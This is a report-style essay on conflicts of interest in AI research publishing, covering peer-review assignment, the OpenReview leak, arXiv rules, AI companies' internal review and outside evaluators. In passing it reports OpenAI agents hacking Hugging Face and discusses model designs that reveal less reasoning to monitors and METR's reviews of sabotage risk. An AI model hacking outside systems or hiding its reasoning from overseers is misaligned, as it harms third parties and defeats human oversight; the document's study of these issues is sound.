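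A strategyproof method can still rank papers badly. Organisers could list them alphabetically, for example, and no reviewer could manipulate the result. Xu and colleagues therefore also required the ranking to respect agreement among reviewers. Suppose every reviewer places the papers she has read from a certain set above all the others she has read. The final ranking must then place a paper from that set above one outside it whenever at least one reviewer compared the two. Partitioning can meet this condition because nobody compares papers from different groups. The researchers also proved that, under mild assumptions about who wrote what, no strategyproof method can guarantee the stronger condition that a paper finishes above another whenever everyone who compared the two preferred it.

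Partitioning leaves fewer qualified reviewers for each paper. If ten people without a conflict could judge Paper A well and five of them are in its group, only five remain. The loss is greatest in small specialisms, because researchers who know a subject well often write papers together and so end up in the same group. Fixed shares can also be unfair, since A and B might be the two best papers at the workshop and only one can be accepted. This problem should be smaller at a conference with thousands of papers, where two large groups are likely to be of similar quality.

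The method also fails if everybody is connected. Xu and colleagues checked submissions to an early ICLR, in 2017, and found that the authors could be divided as required. This would probably not work as well now. A professor with a dozen papers and students at three universities can link hundreds of people, and the links multiply if sharing an employer counts as a conflict of interest. Organisers could break some of these links by excusing the best-connected authors from reviewing, but these are often the most experienced reviewers.

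Partitioning has a more serious weakness when two laboratories are racing to publish the same result. If Carla has made the same discovery as Ana, she may well be assigned Ana's paper to review, because the two are in different groups. The procedure is strategyproof, so Carla can't improve her own paper's position at the workshop, but she can still get Ana's rejected and be the only one to publish the finding that year.

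### Randomised assignment

Jecmen and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2020, in which organisers limit the probability of assigning any particular paper to any particular reviewer, so a rival who bids for a paper can't count on receiving it.

The organisers calculate a match score for every reviewer and paper, using bids, past publications or both. They then cap the probability of any pairing, for example at 50 percent. A computer finds the probabilities that make the average match as good as possible without exceeding the cap or overloading any reviewer. It then assigns reviewers at random according to those probabilities, while ensuring that every paper gets the right number of reviewers.

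In an invented example, a paper needs one reviewer. The rival is the best-qualified candidate, with a match score of 0.9, and the other three score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4.

| Cap | Rival's chance | Other candidates' chances | Average match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | None | 0.90 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% for the 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% for each | 0.70 |

The cap of 50 percent halves the rival's chance and reduces the total match by about 6 percent. Halving her chance again reduces it much more, because the organisers have to bring in someone who barely knows the subject. Results for the 50 percent cap look similar on real data. Jecmen and colleagues found that it preserved more than 90 percent of the best possible total match on data from past conferences.

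That average doesn't show the effect on papers with few qualified reviewers. A paper that needs three reviewers under a 50 percent cap must have at least six candidates, and some topics in AI safety may not have six experts without conflicts. The cap also applies to honest reviewers, so the best person for a paper misses it half the time even when she has no rival work. A ring can weaken the protection by recruiting more members. If four friends all bid for one paper, each with a 50 percent chance, two of them will get it on average unless the organisers limit groups as well as individuals.

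Randomisation works whatever Carla's motive, whether she wants a better ranking, a head start on the same discovery or revenge. But if she does get the paper, randomisation does not make her report any fairer, and the authors will not know that she has it.

AAAI randomised its reviewer assignments for its 2022 conference as a precaution against fraud. It is hard to establish how many conferences do so today, because they seldom publish their full matching rules. Large conferences do not appear to have adopted partitioning. AAAI's newer ban on reciprocal pairs sacrifices less reviewer expertise than randomisation or partitioning, but it does nothing against a reviewer who acts alone.

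### The OpenReview exposure

All these remedies rely on authors not knowing who reviews their papers. In November 2025 this anonymity failed at OpenReview, the website that ICLR and many other machine-learning conferences use for peer review. *ICLR 2026 Response to Security Incident* describes what happened.

On the morning of 27 November, ICLR learned of a bug that let outsiders retrieve the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it about an hour later, but by noon a file with the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, which ICLR put at 45 percent of the conference, was circulating online. Early the next morning, ICLR staff found that someone had posted comments on 600 papers, naming their reviewers.

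Attempts to exploit the names began at once. ICLR received reports of possible collusion between authors and reviewers, and its investigation found that outsiders who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. This was especially damaging because reviewers were still discussing papers with the authors and could change their scores. The bug had existed for about three weeks, since that discussion began, and ICLR heard that people might have been using it as early as 11 November.

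ICLR considered starting again with new reviewers but decided this would create an unreasonable amount of work. It froze the discussion and restored every review and score to what it was when the discussion opened. It then gave each paper a new area chair, whose name had not leaked. The new chairs read the original reviews and the discussion and tried to judge where the discussion would have led. ICLR extended their deadline to 6 January and encouraged them to consult in groups of three on difficult cases. It banned the person who had spread the names widely and rejected the papers of any community members it caught colluding or making threats.

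Resetting the scores removed the effect of any threat or bribe, but it also erased honest changes of mind. An author who had spent two weeks persuading a sceptical reviewer had to hope that the new chair would notice. ICLR later found that chairs had accepted papers with a given level of reviewer support about as often as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. The similar rates make a general breakdown unlikely, but they don't show whether individual papers got a fair decision, because mistaken acceptances and rejections would cancel out.

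The leak affected other conferences less. *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) explains that reviewers for ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared service that handles papers on language processing, had finished nearly all their reports by the time of the leak. ARR replaced the senior people in charge of nine papers as a precaution and promised new reviewers to authors who resubmitted a paper whose reviewers' names had leaked. That promise protects reviewers from retaliation and spares authors from being reviewed again by someone they have come to see as an enemy.

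After the leak, stories spread of authors who had looked up their reviewers and found that a rival had given them a low score. These anecdotes don't establish that the rivals acted in bad faith, because the file named reviewers without giving their reasons, and at a conference where authors review one another, almost anyone could find a competitor among their reviewers. Authors who found that a rival had scored them highly also had much less reason to mention it. Some poor reviews may have been machine-written rather than motivated by rivalry. ICLR ran two detection programs on its reviews that year and alerted area chairs to those that both programs flagged as entirely machine-written.

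The leaked file linked named reviewers to papers, so in principle a researcher could have used it to test whether reviewers with similar work of their own gave lower scores than other reviewers of the same paper. But the reviewers had been promised confidentiality, and NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* treated any use of the leaked names as a serious violation. A conference could run the same test on its own records without exposing anybody.

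The incident also bears on whether reviewers should sign their reports. Critics of signing have struggled to document retaliation, but here reviewers were harassed within days of losing their anonymity. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike reviewers who sign, these reviewers did not choose to be identified. They also lost their anonymity while their scores could still change, so threats could still influence those scores.

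### What arXiv's moderators can stop

Because a preprint gives authors some protection against conference reviewers, arXiv's moderators matter too. A moderator typically screens ten papers in about ten minutes, according to *Volunteer Moderators*, and several people share the work in each category. A minute is enough to spot a paper that is in the wrong section or plainly not research. But arXiv's rules also let moderators decline a paper for lacking originality, novelty or significance, which nobody can assess properly in that time.

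Most submissions pass without trouble, so a moderator who wanted to block a rival would have to flag the paper, an unusual step that colleagues could see. This gives authors some protection, but those whose papers are refused learn very little from the refusal. *Appealing a moderation decision* says that appellate moderators settle most appeals within two weeks but give no detailed reasons. Sometimes arXiv will not consider an appeal until a conventional journal has accepted the paper. After a second refusal, the author can ask the section chair to review an unusual case, but the chair is very unlikely to overrule a moderator on the content.

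A two-week appeal is fast by journal standards, but in a close race even a successful one could come too late. The author's best defence would be to post the paper on another server or a personal website on the day of the refusal.

arXiv tells moderators to treat submissions as privileged information, as reviewers should at a journal. Its public rules do not explicitly tell them to step aside from a competitor's paper. Its code of conduct asks for objectivity in general terms and refers moderators to further guidelines that they can read only through their own accounts, so a rule on competing interests may exist where authors can't see it. Publishing it would cost arXiv nothing. EA Forum (2025), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has published such a rule for its own moderators. They must tell one another about conflicts of interest, and the larger the conflict, the more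 strongly the rule favours putting someone else in charge of the case. The conflicted moderator can still give an opinion, which makes this weaker than full withdrawal.

### The flood of machine-written papers

arXiv has tightened its rules since October 2025 because language models have made it easy to produce something that looks like a paper. Submissions now average 24,000 a month and sometimes exceed 30,000. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that the share of rejected papers had risen and that the number held back for closer inspection had risen faster still. An innocent author is therefore more likely to have to wait, and an author who suspects a rival moderator has one more ordinary explanation to rule out.

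Since 21 January 2026, an email address at a university or research institute no longer exempts newcomers to arXiv from needing an endorsement (Jones, 2026). Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. *Math Endorsement* describes an automatic route to endorsement in mathematics for people who have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted, which should cover many students.

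The change mainly affects newcomers at universities. Independent researchers, who are fairly common in AI safety, could already need an endorsement because they had no institutional address. *Open Letter* (2026), by one such researcher, complains that the system puts outsiders at an unfair disadvantage and that arXiv refused to make an exception after the author disclosed a disability. This is one person's account of one exchange, but people outside universities do have more difficulty finding an endorser because they know fewer established authors.

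A rival can't easily use arXiv's endorsement system to block a competitor, because any qualified author can endorse a newcomer, and a newcomer who is refused can ask many others. Endorsers only have to check that the paper suits the field, not that it is correct. But a newcomer who sends an unpublished paper to a stranger may be showing the result to a competitor before it has a public date. arXiv asks endorsers to keep such papers confidential and advises authors to approach someone they know.

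arXiv has also become stricter about carelessness. An author who posts unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that do not exist, now risks a year's suspension. On returning, some authors must first get their work through peer review elsewhere, typically for three papers. Readers can report suspected cases, and a competitor could certainly be the one to do so. Since arXiv requires incontrovertible evidence, a malicious complaint against a careful author should fail.

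### Position papers and safety arguments

Since October 2025, arXiv's computer-science section has accepted position papers, which argue for a view, and surveys of existing research only if authors show that a journal or conference has accepted them after peer review. According to The Decoder, arXiv said it had received a flood of such papers, many of them machine-written, and that many of the surveys were little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv also says the rule is not strictly new, because it never officially accepted such papers and moderators let them in at their discretion. Ordinary research papers, including those about the social effects of technology, can still be posted before peer review.

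The rule could matter more in AI safety than in most of computer science. Some of the field's central questions are about systems nobody has built, so researchers often have to reason about them without a decisive experiment. Joe Carlsmith's report on the risk that AI systems might seek power, for instance, is a long argument, and it reached arXiv more than a year after he first published it. If he submitted it to the computer-science section today, a moderator could reasonably call it a position paper and ask him to have it peer reviewed first.

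The rule requires such papers to be reviewed before they are posted as preprints. Authors must now show their argument to reviewers before it has a public date on arXiv, and a reviewer who dislikes it can keep it off the server by getting it rejected. Reviewers may have a commercial reason for disliking it if they work for a company whose plans the paper criticises. ICML and NeurIPS have both run tracks for position papers, where authors can get the required review, but only when submissions are open.

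Still, no rival gains control over a particular paper, and an author who wants a public date for her work can post it on a personal website or a forum, though she loses the attention of readers who look for new work mainly on arXiv. An author who can attach an experiment or a formal proof may also avoid the rule, because the paper then counts as research. That could improve some papers but might also encourage people to add a token experiment to an argument that doesn't need one. Nobody outside arXiv can tell how often any of this happens, because the papers arXiv declines leave no public trace there.

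arXiv had a good reason for the rule. A volunteer with a minute per paper can't separate a careful argument from a fluent machine-written one, and before the change the decision depended on that volunteer's discretion. Peer review is slower, but the author normally gets written reasons.

### Who governs arXiv

arXiv left Cornell University on 1 July 2026 and became an independent nonprofit organisation, which it hopes will make it easier to raise money and update its technology. Independence in this sense does not guarantee independent moderation, which depends on who appoints the people in charge. According to *Board of Directors*, Cornell and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, each choose four of the eight directors until July 2031 at the latest. The board can add up to four more. All eight current directors hold posts at universities, research institutes or the foundation,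 and the chair, Ivan Oransky, co-founded Retraction Watch, which reports on withdrawn papers.

The directors do not decide on individual papers. An editorial council sets the moderation standards and creates a committee for each section. The committees and arXiv's staff approve the moderators. Council members must put their personal and professional interests aside, but arXiv's chief executive must approve each appointment to the council. A new chief executive, Penelope Lewis, was due to start in August 2026. arXiv also wants more sponsors and hopes they will reflect all the organisations that use it, including companies, but says its decisions will remain independent. A published rule on competing interests would make that promise easier to check if AI companies became major donors.

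### Alignment forums and a journal

Much work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, first appears on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for specialists. Anyone can read it, but only approved members can post there directly. Others can publish on LessWrong, a larger site that runs on the same software, and Alignment Forum members or moderators can then bring their posts over. LessWrong's moderators also screen new users' first posts.

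A rival on the forum therefore has little power to delay a result. She might keep a post off the specialist site, but it could already be public and dated on LessWrong. Criticism is also public, so the author can answer it and readers can see who made it. Supporters of the forums prefer this to waiting months for anonymous reports.

Credit for a forum post is less secure. Vale and Hyman's test for disclosure requires a stable and widely recognised place, but many machine-learning researchers do not read these forums or think of citing them. Someone who later presents the same idea at a conference, perhaps without knowing of the post, may get most of the recognition. Authors can reduce this risk by turning a post into a preprint, if arXiv will accept it.

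A specialised journal could give alignment research formal review by people who understand it. One proposal would pay reviewers for thorough reports, reject unsuitable papers within about a week and deliver a first review two weeks later. That would be much faster than most journals, but paying reviewers and working quickly would not address rivalry. Alignment is a small field in which many researchers have worked together or for the same few employers, so the editors would often know the researchers whose papers they handle and sometimes compete with them. The journal would need to publish its editors' interests and have someone outside the field take over when an editor has a stake in the result.

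## AI companies' control over their own researchers' papers

Researchers at AI companies usually need their employer's approval to submit a paper to a conference, journal or preprint server. The company can therefore delay or stop a result before anyone at those venues sees it.

In company pre-publication review, the author gives a finished manuscript to colleagues. A research manager may judge its quality, a security specialist may ask whether it would help an attacker, and a lawyer may look for trade secrets and legal risks. Communications staff may also be involved. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying wings had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. The reviewers can approve the paper, ask for changes, hold it or refuse it. Any delay they cause does not show in the published article, because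 the journal receives the paper only after the company has finished its review.

Companies and rival scientists have different reasons to delay a paper. A rival reviewer wants to publish first and has little reason to keep obstructing the paper once she has. A company usually shares the credit when its researchers publish first, but it may want to protect a product, a trade secret or its lead over competitors, and those reasons can last for years. An outside group may eventually find a new method that the company withheld and publish it first, but if the company withholds a finding about a model that only its own staff can use, perhaps nobody else can make the discovery.

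A company reviewing a paper about its own product has a stake in the result, knows the result and can stop the paper, so three of the four questions about an alleged case are easy to answer. The hard question is whether the company delayed the paper because of that stake or would have delayed it anyway for security or legal reasons.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review

In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for studies on dozens of "sensitive topics", including China and bias in Google's services. Internal reviewers had demanded changes to at least three papers on AI to keep them from casting Google's technology in a negative light. A Reuters follow-up published by ARY News, *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, describes what happened to one of them, "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models", which showed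 that people can get a language model to reproduce passages from its training text.

On 8 February 2021, one of its authors, Nicholas Carlini, emailed hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. He wrote that the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They had also required the authors to delete the words "breach" and "sensitive", references to Google technology, and the finding that the AI leaked copyrighted content.

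Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said that it had no issue with the topics but had edited the paper thoroughly because some legal terms were used inaccurately. That reasonably explains removing "breach", which can have a precise legal meaning. It does not explain deleting a finding or changing "concerns" to "considerations", neither of which is a legal term. The paper was still published, and the edits mattered mainly because they altered what the authors appeared to claim, as Robert Gallo's changes to the French AIDS paper had done.

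Early in 2021, after Google had ousted two prominent women from its research staff and rejected their work, research executives told a staff meeting that they were working to regain trust. Jeff Dean, who oversaw the division, said the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and had asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules. Google also promised a questionnaire by the end of June to assess projects for risk and help scientists through the process. Most papers would need no extra vetting. With these reforms, an author could find out earlier what to expect, but as Reuters described them, neither limited how long the vetting could take or gave the author anyone to appeal to.

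### The embargo at Google DeepMind

Google tightened its publication rules again after merging its Google Brain team into DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory, in 2023. The Financial Times reported the change in April 2025. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds that some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI were held back for six months to keep competitors from benefiting from them.

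Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports the scientists' more serious claim, that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind sometimes blocked papers on the vulnerabilities of other AI systems to avoid appearing hostile. If AI companies keep quiet about each other's flaws, they avoid embarrassment, but their customers know less about the products they use.

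DeepMind said that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research. It also acknowledged that the policy had changed, so review almost certainly became stricter. The evidence that it withheld unflattering results is weaker because it comes from unnamed researchers. Several outlets repeat the claim, but they all rely on one newspaper report. An author whose paper the company rejected may also be wrong about the reason. Outsiders would need the manuscript and the reviewers' comments to judge.

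Even an embargo with a fixed end can make researchers lose priority, because scoop protection usually doesn't cover the time before authors submit or post a paper. The six months that PLOS journals allow would only just be enough. One scientist quoted by the Financial Times called a ban on publishing a "career killer".

The stricter rules may have helped drive researchers away. DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in spring 2023, but only about two in summer 2026, according to figures the data company Zeki gave Nolan. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. It also coincided with large pay offers from competitors and a shift towards commercial products, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the rules caused.

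In August 2026 Google announced it would move the roughly 90 people in DeepMind's responsibility team, who assess its models for risks, into the department that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that the plan raised internal concern about the team's independence. Helen King, the team's leader, said publishing its research externally would remain important and the company would support it, according to the Russian-language report *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). The team's managers now answer to people whose job is to defend the company's interests with governments, and a finding that a model is dangerous could make that job harder. The move is not evidence that anyone has held back a paper.

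### OpenAI's economists

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a Wired investigation from December 2025, which claimed that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing findings on the harm AI might do to the economy, such as lost jobs, and that at least two employees had left over it. According to the article, the head of OpenAI's economic research team, Aaron Chatterji, reported to the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane.

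Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) reports OpenAI's answer that it had only expanded the team's scope. That could be true even if the team had also become more cautious about bad news.

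Wired had four sources for its story, and the articles that repeated it do not independently confirm it. Cunningham's message is better evidence because he put his name to it, but he was describing the team's general direction. Gizmodo mentions that the team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, but a favourable result suggests censorship only if the company held back an unfavourable one of similar quality.

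Complaints about OpenAI's review predate this dispute. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, left in 2024 and said that the constraints on publishing had "become too much". He said OpenAI was so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he struggled to publish on all the topics important to him. On his account, no single person needed to want a paper stopped. An author may give up if several departments each raise a modest objection.

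### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A researcher who expects a slow or hostile review may be tempted to share a finding informally. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over informal contacts, although the dispute is not known to have involved a paper awaiting approval.

That July, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods, had hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, investigate the incident. METR's main technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit.

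Korbak and his colleague Mikita Balesni were also worried about how future models would be built. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to notice misbehaviour, but some AI companies were considering designs in which models would write out less of it. According to a Wall Street Journal reconstruction carried by Mint, Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says he removed company secrets from the OpenAI proposal and shared it with Greenblatt after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.

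On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked Balesni, Korbak and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had been exchanging disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

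OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed. In a note reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they denied that OpenAI had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

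The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

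Outsiders cannot check either account, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. The disappearing messages might have settled part of the dispute. Korbak calls such messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone, but their deletion also left the researchers without a record that could have cleared them.

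The case also shows that general permission to talk to someone does not necessarily cover every subject or every app. Balesni says he had approval to talk to Greenblatt, and OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, yet the company objected to how they did it. A detailed argument about whether people can monitor a new design is also hard to make without describing the design, which is among the things OpenAI guards most closely. Mint reports that Anthropic, a competitor, tells its staff to share information with METR but excludes model architectures.

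Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be understandable even if the dismissals were justified. Employees who do not know exactly what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe, so the most cautious response is to have none. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the three researchers' complaint that employees are "unclear on where they stand".

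### The case for review

Companies have good reasons to read their researchers' papers before publication. Once a design is published, every competitor and hostile government can use it. Theft is also a real risk, and police arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting room shortly before the dismissals. Some papers contain dangerous details. Instructions for extracting private text from a model help attackers as well as the engineers who have to fix the flaw, and a paper testing whether a model can assist with biological weapons may need to leave out the model's best answers. A company may also have legal duties to protect personal data or a customer's secrets.

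Secrecy about methods can serve safety. After The Information's story, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but worried publicly about starting an industry-wide race to build models that people can't monitor. If a technique makes models both more powerful and harder to understand, publishing it could encourage others to copy it. Embargoing such a paper might be wise, even if its author loses priority as a result.

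But most of these reasons justify removing a passage or waiting until engineers have fixed a fault, not withholding a finding that a product performs worse than its competitors. One test is whether the reviewer would raise the same objection if the result had favored the product. A working recipe for an attack is dangerous whichever company it embarrasses, but a company objects to a word like "concerns" only when it refers to the company's own technology.

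### Keeping review from becoming a veto

Suppose a researcher finds that her company's chatbot gives unsafe medical advice in Portuguese. The product head wants to delay publication until after a launch in Brazil, then until after the next version. A year later the paper is still "in review", and because nobody has refused it, she has no decision to challenge.

Five rules would make it much harder for an AI company to use internal review to delay its researchers' papers. Reviewers would have to state in writing which passages they object to and why. If they gave no such reason within 30 days, the researcher could publish. Someone with no stake in the product concerned would rule on any objection, and the researcher could appeal to a person outside that chain of command. Each year, the company would publish how many papers it was holding and for how long.

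| Safeguard | Closest publicly reported step |
|---|---|
| Written grounds | Google promised clearer rules and a risk questionnaire in 2021 |
| Deadline | DeepMind's six-month embargo, though it reportedly refuses some papers outright |
| Decision-maker without a product stake | None known |
| Appeal | None known |
| Public count of papers held | None known |

Neither of the first two steps is a full safeguard. A company can learn about a paper's risks from a questionnaire and still refuse publication without explaining why, and an embargo limits the delay only if the paper comes out when it ends.

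The third rule is the most difficult, because nearly everyone at a company gains when its products sell. Outside scientists could decide disputed cases under a confidentiality agreement, if the head of a product could not dismiss them. They would still need the company's own specialists to explain the security risks, and those specialists could exaggerate them. A public count is easier to introduce but also easier to evade, because a paper never enters the figures if a manager tells the researcher not to bother writing it. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who were trying to publish on the risks of advanced AI.

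### What whistleblower law protects

A researcher who believes that a withheld finding reveals a serious danger may be able to report it to the authorities. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, bars their developers from preventing certain disclosures or punishing employees for making them. According to the text on FindLaw, the law covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or power to investigate the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk.

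Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets a high bar for a catastrophic risk, defining it as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act protects any employee who reports a violation of it, but when a danger breaks no rule, it protects only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents. Employees must also have an employment contract under California law to be protected.

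Large developers must provide an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. Tech Policy Press explains that they must update the whistleblower every month and their directors at least every quarter. The companies are not known to offer authors anything this close to a deadline, but the requirement applies to the investigation of the danger, and the paper can stay unpublished throughout.

The law would do little for most of the researchers in these disputes. Carlini's finding about copyright and Cunningham's work on the economy have little to do with catastrophic risk. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, who could count as protected recipients if he reasonably believed the new designs posed a catastrophic danger. Greenblatt would not count, because protected recipients do not include outside researchers, journals or newspapers. But if the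 three could show that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons, such as mishandling information.

British law protects disclosures on more subjects, including crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health and safety, if the worker reasonably believes the disclosure is in the public interest. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. In October 2026, two former researchers at DeepMind in Britain drew attention to a clause in their contracts that banned them from criticising Google for life. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, complained that the clause had no exemption for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

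Google told staff on 30 October that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and later said it had removed the lifelong part from contracts for new employees. It has not changed existing contracts. A researcher who signed one can probably report a danger to health lawfully, but she has to decide herself whether what she wants to say qualifies, and her employer may disagree.

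## Outside evaluators' right to publish what they find

An external evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or examines its safety practices. Unlike the company's own researchers, the evaluator's staff don't need a company manager to approve everything they write. But they need the company's permission to see anything the public can't, such as an unreleased model or a log of what its AI agents did. The company usually grants that permission by contract, and the contract may let it approve the report or redact specified information before publication, so the company can delay a finding about itself.

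### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Companies also have influence outside their contracts, because they decide whom to invite. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". If an evaluator publishes an embarrassing report, the company may pick a different one next time.

Funding can add to the pressure. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face hack, relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. Companies do give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research and engineering, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic, by contrast, pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding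 its own independent evaluator* that when Anthropic announced the deal, it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. A month later, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed what Anthropic wants from evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they examine and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but the loss may matter more to Faculty, the specialist AI business within Accenture that leads the work.

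### METR's earlier terms

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its published reviews still contain the longest public record of how an evaluator and a company divide control over a report.

In October 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on whether the company's models might sabotage its work. Anthropic wrote the case for safety and METR criticised it. Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted drafts, so METR could see exactly what would be withheld from the public. Anthropic also supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). METR then considered, among other things, whether Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions, and concluded that on balance they did.

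This arrangement lets a reader who cannot see the missing text rely on someone who has seen it. It works only if the evaluator reviews the version the company publishes. In March 2026 METR published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix explaining how the reviews differed. METR (2026) also promised an updated review if Anthropic changed the public report in ways that materially affected METR's opinions. Without such a promise, a company could win approval for one draft and publish another.

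A company can also withhold information by leaving it out of a report rather than redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about another Anthropic report, notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

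METR took a broader approach in February and March 2026, when it examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR might disclose, but METR says they had no editorial control over the public report. This is much better than giving companies a veto, although a company can still make an argument much less convincing by withholding the facts behind it.

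METR began its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* with a statement about redactions, saying that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but they know what it is vouching for. METR had no power over companies that did not take part, so a company that expected an unflattering result could have stayed out.

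### From promise to contract in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models and to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. According to Reuters, he said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman also promised employee-like access at OpenAI, and within days the company said that assessors should have "editorial independence". It added that evaluators should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and that companies should be able to protect sensitive information. Neither company had yet settled who would decide what was sensitive.

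That month evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. At the end of September President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It listed independent evaluation among four safety measures but did not specify how to carry it out, so the companies and evaluators had to settle that in private contracts.

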